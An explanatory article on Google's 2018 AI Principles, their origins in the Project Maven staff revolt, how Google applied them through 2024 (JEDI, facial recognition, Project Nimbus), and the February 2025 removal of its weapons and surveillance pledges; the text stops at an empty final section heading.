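# Google's AI Principles of 2018 and the 2025 removal of the weapons and surveillance pledges

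## Project Maven and what the 2018 principles said

Google's AI Principles are the company's published rules for its work on artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, issued them on 7 June 2018. They set out seven objectives and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced them with three broad principles and no exclusions. Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that Google agreed that year to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

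Google wrote the 2018 principles in response to a staff revolt over a contract with the US Department of Defense. Several of their phrases are hard to understand without knowing what the contract involved.

### Google's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. Pentagon drones recorded more video than human analysts could watch, and Maven's first task was to use machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* made Google's role public in March 2018. It reported that Maven initially aimed to detect objects in as many as 38 categories, and that it let the Pentagon track individuals as they came and went from different places. The military had reportedly been using Maven against Islamic State since December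 2017.

Google won its contract in September 2017 and held it through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, on terms that required both companies to agree to any press release. Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, according to internal emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was for "only" $9 million. In the same emails, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, wrote that she expected spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, though she may have meant the Pentagon's total budget for Maven. Black also linked the deal to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, apparently referring to a $10 billion contract that Google later decided not to bid for.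 Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, was worried about press coverage and called the deal "red meat to the media".

A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said a person would review whatever the software flagged, and that it would be used only for "non-offensive" purposes. In April, Google added that the same object-recognition software was available to any of its cloud customers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*.

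An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept describes closer involvement. In October 2017, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product and would start testing it in June 2018. Engineers kept revising the product, including its user interface, with the military. They first worked on detection, classification and "(limited) tracking" of certain classes of objects, and were considering how to take on "more challenging use-cases". This is compatible with Google's public statements, since engineers can build a custom product from open-source parts, but those statements left out the custom work.

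### The petition, the resignations and the decision to leave

Many employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when information about it circulated on an internal mailing list. Some of them then wrote an open letter to Pichai, which Global News printed. They asked Google to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Greene had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. This did not satisfy the signatories. UPI (2018) reported that they feared the military could eventually use Google's output for drone strikes anyway. They also did not accept that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon justified Google's. Common Dreams (2018) quoted their statement that Google's "direct reach into the lives of billions of users" set it apart.

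The number of signatures grew over the spring. *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, cited more than 3,100. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* reported more than 4,000 in June.

Sources disagree about how many people resigned, but the best-supported figure is about a dozen. Gizmodo reported that number after speaking to several of those leaving and learning what others had written in an internal document. The Intercept (2018) wrote "nearly a dozen". Peter Asaro, an academic who organised the researchers' letter, wrote "more than a dozen", slightly above the Gizmodo figure he cited. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens"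 and named no source. Some of those who left thought that humans, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, and some thought that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others complained that executives had become less open and had stopped listening.

Greene told cloud staff on 1 June 2018 that Google would not renew the contract. According to Gizmodo's report, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. These reported reasons had little to do with ethics. The Intercept noted that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts, and reported that the Maven work would end in March 2019. The Associated Press (2018) put the end date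 at the end of 2019, but it also described an 18-month deal, which would end in March 2019 if counted from September 2017.

### The seven objectives

Pichai published the principles six days after Greene's announcement. Google undertook to assess its AI applications against seven objectives:

1. Google would aim for social benefit, and would proceed where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
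2. It would try to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, especially over characteristics such as race, gender, income and religious belief.
3. It would build and test its systems for safety, and in appropriate cases monitor them after deployment.
4. It would make its systems accountable to people by allowing for feedback, explanation and appeal, and would keep them under "appropriate human direction and control".
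5. It would build in privacy, with an opportunity for notice and consent and with control over the use of data.
6. It would hold to high standards of scientific excellence and share what it learned.
7. It would make AI available for uses that accord with the other principles, and work to limit harmful or abusive ones.

The last of these matters most when the customer is a government, because it concerns what other people do with Google's technology. Google listed four factors for judging a likely use. The first was primary purpose, including how closely a product was related to a harmful use or how easily someone could adapt it to one. The second was uniqueness, meaning whether the technology was available only from Google or more generally. The third was scale, meaning whether the use would have a significant impact. The fourth was the nature of Google's involvement, which could range from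 offering general-purpose tools to integrating tools for a customer or building a custom solution. Google gave the factors no weights and set no threshold for refusing a sale.

Google promised only to "work to limit" bad uses. Kelleher relayed CNBC's observation that this was less explicit than earlier Google guidelines, and that Google had reportedly changed the wording because it could not control every use of its technology. Greene (2018) conceded the same thing in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, on the day the principles came out.

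### The four excluded applications

Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google listed four areas in which it would not "design or deploy" AI. Those verbs describe Google's own actions. If a customer built a weapon on general-purpose Google software, one could argue that the customer had designed and deployed it, and that only the softer seventh objective applied.

The list began with technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". The word "overall" made this a net judgement, as the next sentence explained. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and it would add safety constraints. This restates the balancing test of the first objective. A technology that did serious harm could still pass if Google itself judged that it would do enough good, so the pledge was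 not an absolute ban.

The weapons pledge had no balancing test. It covered weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". A weapon did not have to be autonomous to fall under it, so the pledge was a good deal wider than a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, those that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Most of the difficulty is in the qualifying words:

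- "Principal" lets through a product that only occasionally or incidentally helps to injure someone.
- "Purpose or implementation" covers both what a product is for and how someone puts it to work, so a harmless design would not be a complete defence.
- "Directly facilitate" extends the pledge beyond the weapon to some of the things that help it find its mark, without fixing how far.
- "Injury to people" leaves out damage to property. Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at Oxford, told his Twitter followers as much, and Bloomberg reported his point that cyberattacks and autonomous weapons aimed at buildings might still be allowed.

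It is also unclear whether the qualifying words apply to weapons or only to the "other technologies". Kelleher read them as applying to both, so that Google would avoid only weapons whose main purpose was injury. But Pichai wrote in the same post, without qualification, that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons", which suggests the stricter reading that the pledge covered all weapons.

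The surveillance pledge excluded technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It therefore permitted surveillance that met those norms, which Google did not name. Asaro told Bloomberg that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance were all in dispute internationally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argued that the standard would be very low if "accepted" meant what governments commonly do, since many countries spy on the citizens of nearly all the others (EFF 2018). It wanted Google to build no AI surveillance systems, or at least to adopt the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, which civil-society groups had drawn up to apply human rights law to surveillance.

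The last item on the list was technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This exclusion, too, relied on a standard outside the text, and EFF pointed out that governments had not settled how many of those principles apply to AI. The word "purpose" narrows the exclusion further. The Conversation's *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* noted that the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights cover the effects of a company's actions as well as their purpose. A system with a lawful aim and unlawful side effects would fall outside Google's exclusion and be subject to the balancing test instead.

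Pichai also gave examples of military work that Google meant to continue: cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He wrote that Google would "actively look for more ways" to help. Neither the examples nor the exclusions included intelligence analysis, Maven's field.

His post said that Google was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. A later version of the text, Google's *AI Principles*, added a more specific line directly below the four exclusions: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google did not say how it would change the list, whom it would consult, or whether it would give notice.

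### Would the text have forbidden Maven?

Maven is a hard case for this wording because Google's software labelled objects in video but did not fire weapons. The staff letter fairly called Maven a "customized AI surveillance engine", but the project would breach the surveillance pledge only if drone surveillance in a war zone violated an accepted norm. Whether Maven breached the principles depends mainly on the weapons pledge.

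The argument that the principles permitted Maven starts with Greene's description of the work as "low-res object identification" whose overarching intent was to save lives. The software flagged an image, an analyst looked at it, and someone else later made any decision to strike. Armed forces also use drone footage for many purposes other than choosing targets, so it is difficult to call injury the principal purpose of a program that labels objects such as trucks. The word "directly" means something only if it excludes some contributions to an attack, and a label several human decisions away from a missile is plausibly one of them.

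Maven's own leaders, however, described it in terms of weapons. Maven's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, told an industry audience in 2017 that people and computers had to work together to help weapon systems detect objects. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon wanted bidders to help analysts interpret images from a fleet of 1,100 drones to improve the targeting of bombing strikes. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who started Maven, told Bloomberg (2018) that it "might wind up with us taking a shot", though he thought it could easily save lives too. If finding the target is a necessary step in a strike, then software built to find targets faster facilitates injury about as directly as anything short of the weapon can. The word "implementation" supports this reading because it makes battlefield use relevant.

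The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) quoted the academics' further warning that commanders who came to trust object recognition would be tempted to reduce or remove human review. This warning is more relevant to the seventh objective, which explicitly considers adaptability to harmful use, than to the weapons pledge, which concerns a product's principal purpose. Maven does poorly under most of the objective's four factors. It was close to a harmful use, the Pentagon wanted it for a large drone fleet, and Google's engineers were tailoring it to the customer. Only the uniqueness factor counts in its favour, because it used open-source components. But Google had promised only to evaluate uses in light of the factors, so a poor result did not oblige it to refuse.

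Google gave two slightly different accounts of how the principles would have applied to Maven. It told Bloomberg that it would not have bid for Maven if the principles had existed. In The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons*, a representative said that Google would likely have stayed out because the work was too close for comfort, even though it was hypothetically permitted because it was "non-offensive". On that account, Google would have declined Maven at its own discretion, and a later management could have chosen to take it without violating the wording of the principles.

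Google's conduct fits this reading. Greene wrote that the company honours its contracts, so work on Maven was to continue for some nine months after the principles took effect. If the weapons pledge had covered Maven, Google would have been in breach for those nine months, unless it changed the work without disclosing it. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over and would run some of the workloads on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, but not on its AI services. Walker described the transition as consistent with the AI Principles and wrote that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. Google therefore stopped building Maven's AI but went on renting computing power to the project, which makes sense only if the difference between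 a custom solution and a general-purpose tool matters a great deal.

### The criticism in 2018

Few critics dismissed the principles outright. EFF recommended that other technology companies consider similar guidelines, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh congratulated Google on taking the lead. Even BloombergQuint's scornful commentary *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) acknowledged that Google had been explicit about weapons. It found "lawyerly hedging" nearly everywhere else and joked that, with its balancing test, the company had discovered utilitarianism.

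Human rights specialists raised more serious objections to that test. ARTICLE 19's *Google*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for free expression, pointed out that Google had left "harm" vague and had not explained how it would weigh harm to one group of users against benefit to another. An article in The Conversation objected to weighing total harms and benefits at all, because a company may not sacrifice the rights of a few people to benefit many. Google's other exclusions involve no such weighing, but they answer this objection only in part because they cover a limited set of purposes. The Conversation article also asked who would decide what counted as "appropriate" human control, and noted that people harmed by Google's AI had no way to bring a claim.

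Enforcement was the other main complaint. EFF wanted independent and transparent review, without which the public would have to rely on Google's secret internal processes. The Associated Press report *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai had not specified how Google would be accountable for keeping to the principles, apart from making them public. Employees who spoke to Bloomberg called the reception inside Google lukewarm. One who had signed the petition thought the principles did not go far enough and the surveillance language was too cautious, but was glad that Google had addressed the issue.

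Pichai had tried to head off this kind of criticism in the post itself. He wrote that the principles were "not theoretical concepts" but "concrete standards" that would govern research and product development and affect business decisions. The wording is reasonably concrete on weapons but vague on surveillance and human rights, where Google relied on outside standards that it did not identify. The principles' effect on Google's conduct depended on how the company applied them. A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that Google planned to add the principles to its existing product reviews and to set up an internal board that year to enforce them.

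## How Google applied the principles from 2018 to 2024

In December 2018, six months after publishing the principles, Google described the system it had set up to apply them to new projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation team" of ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists, lawyers and others made the first assessments and ran the process day to day. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge. A council of senior executives, which Google later called the Advanced Technology Review Council, handled the hardest cases and those that affected several products.

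### A case under review

*The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page outline from Google, describes four steps. The first was intake, when any team could ask for a review. Reviewers also considered new research papers and product ideas, and they identified the principles at stake. In the second step, analysis, they estimated the scale of the likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security, and applied precedents from earlier reviews. They then decided whether Google should pursue the application, and their decision could become a precedent. In the last step, adjustment, they recommended tests and changes to reduce the risks.

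A credit-scoring request from 2020 went through most of these steps. That September, according to a 2021 Reuters report carried by NDTV, a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud thought this market could be worth billions of dollars a year. *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022) describes the cloud unit's own two ethics committees. Iced Tea reviewed building blocks that many customers might use, and Lemonaid reviewed systems that a customer wanted Google to build for it.

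The request went to Lemonaid, which had precedents to apply. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the product committee had reviewed credit scoring in 2019 and concluded that a product built with current data could harm people because of their gender or race, contrary to the second objective. Lemonaid had also rejected three similar proposals over the previous year. In October 2020 it voted unanimously against this one too and adopted a policy of declining all creditworthiness deals until Google could address the bias.

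Accounts differ on who held this veto. Reuters described Lemonaid as about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Google described the deal committee as four senior executives who all had to agree, so any one of them could block a deal or escalate it. Perhaps the larger group discussed cases and the four executives decided them.

Imagen, a model that generates images from text, is a clearer example of adjustment. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) says that reviewers worried about deepfakes and harmful stereotypes, so Google at first stopped the model from generating people, even in internal tests. Staff who tried it were disappointed, since other companies' models could generate people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google allowed images of people whose faces were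 not photorealistic. It still withheld Imagen from the public in 2022 because the model reproduced social stereotypes. A year later, Google reported that it had weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and had agreed to make photorealistic images of people available with filters and strict testing.

### The number of reviews

Google had carried out more than 100 reviews by December 2018. It reported "hundreds" for 2022 and more than 500 for 2023. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) described the 2023 number as more than double the previous year's. Most of the 2023 reviews dealt with putting generative AI into products.

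These totals give little evidence of how strict the reviewers were. They combine refusals with approvals, and military contracts with consumer products, so they do not show how many military deals Google turned down. They also count reviews rather than products, and LaMDA, an experimental chatbot model, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022. Google wrote in 2022 that reviewers approved most launches if the team followed their suggestions. It named government-related projects and surveillance among the areas that received particular attention in 2023.

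Google made its vague surveillance pledge more definite in 2022. After consulting Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, it settled on four minimum norms for acceptable surveillance: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. These were close to what the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for in 2018. Under a pilot framework, reviewers would ask what the surveillance was for and who would carry it out, then choose safeguards, such as contract terms that restricted features or independent monitoring of how customers used the product. Google illustrated the framework with an easy case, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images.

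### JEDI and facial recognition

The first prominent military test of the principles came on 8 October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, Google said it withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with the 2018 principles, and because parts of the contract were beyond its government security certifications.

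The second reason may have been enough by itself, because Google would probably have struggled to win the contract even without ethical doubts. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional certification to handle government data at a "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. In April 2019 the Pentagon eliminated Oracle and IBM, and a spokeswoman told Capaccio and Nix (2019) that only Amazon and Microsoft had met the minimum requirements.

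Google also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors, so it evidently did not think the principles ruled out all cloud work for the military. It seems to have worried that the whole contract was too open-ended, because Pentagon officials intended JEDI to support systems that did not yet exist, and the winner might have had little control over their use. JEDI is therefore decent evidence that Google considered the principles in a large commercial decision, but poor evidence that they determined it.

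Facial recognition is a better example, because Google gave up business it could have pursued. In a statement published by Google in December 2018, Walker announced that Google Cloud, "unlike some other companies", would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technology and policy questions. The executive council had endorsed this proposal from the cloud business and advised it to develop narrower products. After several years of work, and after the council approved again, Google released a tightly restricted tool for recognising celebrities.

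It was a pause on one kind of product rather than a ban on face recognition. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Walker had not specified which questions Google needed to answer, or whether it would refuse police and military buyers. The council was similarly cautious in 2020, when it held back new services that read emotions from faces, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. Iced Tea then blocked 13 emotions that Google had planned to add to an existing tool.

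### The outside council and the break-up of the review team

Google had promised in 2018 to add an external advisory group to these internal bodies. On 26 March 2019, it named the eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times that year, discuss hard questions such as facial recognition, and publish a summary. Its role was to advise, and Walker's announcement gave it no power to stop a project.

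Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days later. An online petition had called for the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her public positions. One other member had already resigned, and the choice of a drone company's chief executive had revived concerns about military AI, according to Inquirer's *Google Breaks up Artificial Intelligence Ethics Board*. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions and consulted BSR and other specialists in later years, but they advised at Google's invitation.

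Google's responsible AI innovation team started with half a dozen full-time employees. Google moved it into the company's compliance office in 2022 and broke it up in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, had left suddenly and that 90% of its staff had moved to the trust and safety team, in the global affairs division. Some employees doubted whether Google would still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

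Google had defended the general direction in its 2023 report, writing that it was building AI reviews into company-wide risk management so that it could handle more of them and comply with new laws. The argument is reasonable, since the number of reviews was growing fast, and moving reviewers to another department need not make them less strict. But compliance staff usually check products against legal requirements, and the 2018 principles mattered most where Google had promised to do more than the law required.

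### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred either company from shutting down its services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies.

Four months before the Project Nimbus deal, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants told executives that the customers would include Israel's defence ministry and its security agency, and that Google's services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The New York Times disclosed the documents containing these warnings in a report carried by Deccan Herald. *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), published by The Intercept, describes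 an internal report acknowledging that Google could not control what Israel and its military did with the technology. The internal report recommended that Google get additional assurances, but The Intercept could not establish whether anyone offered them. BSR apparently went further, advising that the contract bar the Israeli military from buying or using Google's AI tools, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

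Google has consistently replied that Nimbus is for ordinary government work on its commercial cloud, that the ministries agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work is "not directed at" secret or sensitive military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence agencies. The Intercept reported in *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) that Google's general terms of service do not cover the deal, which apparently has "adjusted" terms instead. Pichai described Nimbus as a request from Israel's finance ministry, but KQED pointed out that the Israeli government also lists the defence ministry and the army among the bodies leading the project.

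There is also evidence that Google dealt directly with the military. TIME saw a draft contract from March 2024 under which Google would bill the defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting to help "multiple units" use automation technologies. The copy was unsigned, but a Google employee had noted that the parties would sign it offline. The Washington Post later found that as recently as November 2024 the army had asked for access to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, to build an assistant for processing documents and audio. The New Arab noted in its summary of that report that the documents did not make clear how the army might have used Google's AI in its operations.

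None of this proves that Google broke the weapons pledge, which applied to what Google itself designed or deployed. The contract is harder to reconcile with the seventh objective, under which Google promised to work to limit harmful uses, because a supplier that cannot cut off a particular ministry has given up its main means of limiting them. Microsoft kept that option, and in September 2025 it cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some services after an investigation into mass surveillance. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal researcher quoted in Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, said that the UN guiding principles require companies to conduct due diligence, and likened Google's position to handing the army "a blank check". Google declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about its control over the project.

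The comparison with JEDI is also awkward for Google. In 2018, one reason it gave for not bidding was that it had no assurance about how a military customer would use its technology in the future. Three years later, its own advisers gave it a similar warning, but it went ahead. One possible explanation is that Cloud's deal committee reviewed custom AI work that went beyond generally available products, so a sale of standard cloud services to a defence ministry might never have come before it. Executives plainly knew about the risks by another route, however.

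### The DeepMind letter and the drone-footage complaint

Nimbus also caused dissent at Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI lab. In August 2024, TIME reported that nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the lab's staff, had signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future.

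The 2018 principles did not rule out all military work, although the signatories argued that they did. Pichai had said from the start that Google would keep working with armed forces. The signatories had a stronger case based on DeepMind's own history. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the lab's technology would never be used by the military or for surveillance. DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the technology, but the board met only once, and the looser 2018 principles soon replaced it.

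Google replied that it complied with its principles, and repeated its description of Nimbus. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms bound its cloud customers. Her answer depended on Google being able to enforce those terms, but several Google workers had told TIME that compliance might be impossible to check because, for privacy reasons, the company had only limited insight into how governments used its infrastructure. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

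The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described a complaint that a former Google employee filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025. According to the complaint, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google Cloud's support staff in July 2024 to help make Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The sender's name matched that of an employee at CloudEx, an Israeli company that the former Google employee identified as an army contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and after several messages the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself.

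Google denied any breach. It said it had given standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Post noted that Google's video service charges 15 cents a minute to track objects after 1,000 free minutes. If similar prices applied, $200 would cover nearly 40 hours of footage a month, which is little for an army but might still be enough for meaningful use.

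Google's reply also concerns scale, which was one factor under the seventh objective but not a condition of the weapons pledge. Finding vehicles and soldiers in drone video is close to what Maven did, and Google had said Maven was too close for comfort. In Google's favour, answering a question about an existing product is very different from designing a weapon, and the complaint cited no specific evidence that the footage came from operations in Gaza. The episode does reveal a gap in the review system, which Google had set up to assess new projects, products and deals, not support requests about products already on sale.

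The former employee said that Google's ethics review had been "robust" for many of their own projects, but that the company had a double standard for Israel and Gaza. The wider record is consistent with the first claim and gives some support to the second. Reviewers delayed or stopped products that Google could have sold, mostly because of bias, stereotyping or misuse of images of people. The disputed cases involved governments that bought services Google already sold. Google had much less control in those cases, and had given up some of that control in the Nimbus contract.

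Reviewers could refuse a deal, but their authority came from the executives above them, who weighed business opportunities against ethical risks and could reorganise the reviewers at will. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters in 2021 that truly independent and transparent ethics committees inside companies would be the best solution, but that he did not think they were realistic. The former employee who complained to the SEC could not ask it to enforce the 2018 principles, and instead had to argue that Google had misled investors by publishing them.

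## What changed in February 2025, and the arguments for and against

Google's website still listed the four excluded applications on 30 January 2025, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by Jewish World Review. On 4 February Google replaced the whole text of its principles. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, announced the new version in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post that also covered the company's annual report on AI safety. They described three "core tenets" and did not mention the exclusions. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to the blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google declined to answer the Washington Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

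### The two texts compared

The three headings of the 2025 version are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together".

| Subject | 2018 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Excluded, unless benefits substantially outweigh risks | No exclusion |
| Weapons | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Excluded | Not mentioned |
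| International law and human rights | Excluded technologies whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback should "align with" them |
| Balancing test | Likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks and downsides | Likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Harmful uses by others | Google will "work to limit" them, using four factors | Safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
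| People affected by a system | Feedback, explanation and appeal | Feedback |
| Privacy | Notice, consent and control over data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Custom work or general-purpose tool | One of the four factors | Only in the accompanying blog post |

Google kept the balancing test almost word for word, but it is now the first item under "bold innovation". Google's annual *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) described it as "core" to the principles.

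The change on human rights is easy to miss because both versions contain the phrase "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." In 2018 Google said it would not pursue technologies whose purpose contravened those principles. In 2025 it promised human oversight, due diligence and ways of giving feedback, and said that these should fit the same principles of law and human rights, as well as users' goals and social responsibility. Google did not say which should prevail if user goals and human rights conflict, as they may if the user is a security service.

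The new version is a little stronger in places. It adds "due diligence", which companies are expected to carry out under the UN guiding principles. Google also now promises monitoring without the old qualification "in appropriate cases".

Manyika and Hassabis added two assurances in the post. Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, and the company would consider whether a project needed bespoke research or relied on widely available technology. They did not say whether bespoke work would count for or against a project. The 2018 principles included this distinction among the factors for judging harmful uses, so a custom product presumably called for more caution.

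### Three cases under both versions

Suppose an army asks Google to build software that finds enemy soldiers in drone video and sends their positions to an artillery crew. Google would have had to refuse under the 2018 version, because the software's main purpose is to directly help injure people. The 2025 version would allow Google to accept if it judged that the benefits, such as fewer misdirected shells, substantially outweighed the risks. The reference to international law would not rule out the project, since the laws of war allow attacks on enemy soldiers.

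The second case is a government that wants face recognition to track dissidents. The surveillance pledge ruled this out, at least once Google had settled on its four minimum norms in 2022. A reviewer who fairly applied the 2025 version would probably refuse too, and could cite its line on human rights. But the reviewer would now have to win an argument about risks and benefits instead of showing that the surveillance broke a norm. Google's terms of use, which Manyika and Hassabis also mentioned, prohibit illegal uses, but that helps little where the government has made dissent a crime.

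The 2018 and 2025 versions lead to similar results if Google sells an army a general model such as Gemini. The weapons pledge would probably have allowed the sale because injuring people is not the model's principal purpose, although the word "implementation" left room for argument if the army used it mainly for targeting. Google would still have had to "work to limit" harmful uses and consider the four factors. Under the 2025 version, it has to apply the balancing test and put safeguards in place.

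The revision therefore affected custom weapons work most, and sales of general-purpose AI much less. This matters for judging Google's reasons, because the first one it gave was that AI had become general-purpose.

### Google's reasons

Manyika and Hassabis wrote that AI had moved from "a niche research topic" to a technology that billions of people used and countless organisations built on. This was a problem for the 2018 wording, which referred to a technology's principal purpose, because that test is not very useful for a model that can write poems, summarise intelligence reports and debug missile software. The problem is a reason to write a better rule for general models, but the purpose of a product built as a weapon is as easy to identify as it was in 2018.

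Hassabis developed the point in an interview reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying that there were now "tons of models", including Chinese and open-source ones, and that much of the technology had become a commodity. If an army can download a good model for free, Google achieves less by refusing to sell it one. This argument, too, is weaker for bespoke work, where few companies can do what Google can. Hassabis drew the same distinction in an April interview with TIME, saying that for bespoke work Google planned to concentrate on areas where it was "uniquely suited", such as cyber defence and biosecurity. The 2018 version excluded neither, and Pichai had named cybersecurity as military work that Google would continue.

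The post also cited common standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and individual democracies. Google based its progress report on a framework from the US standards institute NIST, whose four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. It had also gained ISO certification for the Gemini app and Google Cloud. These standards help a company manage risk, and could reasonably replace some of what Google wrote in 2018 about testing and safety. They are a poor substitute for the 2018 exclusions, because a company can manage risk carefully while building a weapon.

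The week after the post appeared, Hassabis said that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that such agreement was getting harder to reach, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). If he was right, a company's own limits had become more important.

The remaining reason was geopolitical. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Only this reason, of the three, directly supports dropping the weapons pledge. Anyone who thinks democracies need better weapons to defend themselves, and that Google could help build them, has a reason to reject a rule against doing so.

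However, it does not support everything Google did. It could justify an exception for democratic governments, but the 2025 version does not limit which governments Google may work for. It also does not justify dropping the surveillance pledge or the exclusion on human rights. Those covered only technologies that violated accepted norms or had a purpose contrary to widely accepted rights, and Manyika and Hassabis themselves wanted democracies to be guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". A race also brings risks, and Hassabis told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

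Google may also have had reasons it did not give. AFP noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and after Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had loosened their own limits on military work in 2024, according to *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. None of this proves Google's motive, but competition for military customers would explain the removal of the weapons pledge better than new ISO standards do.

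### Supporters and critics

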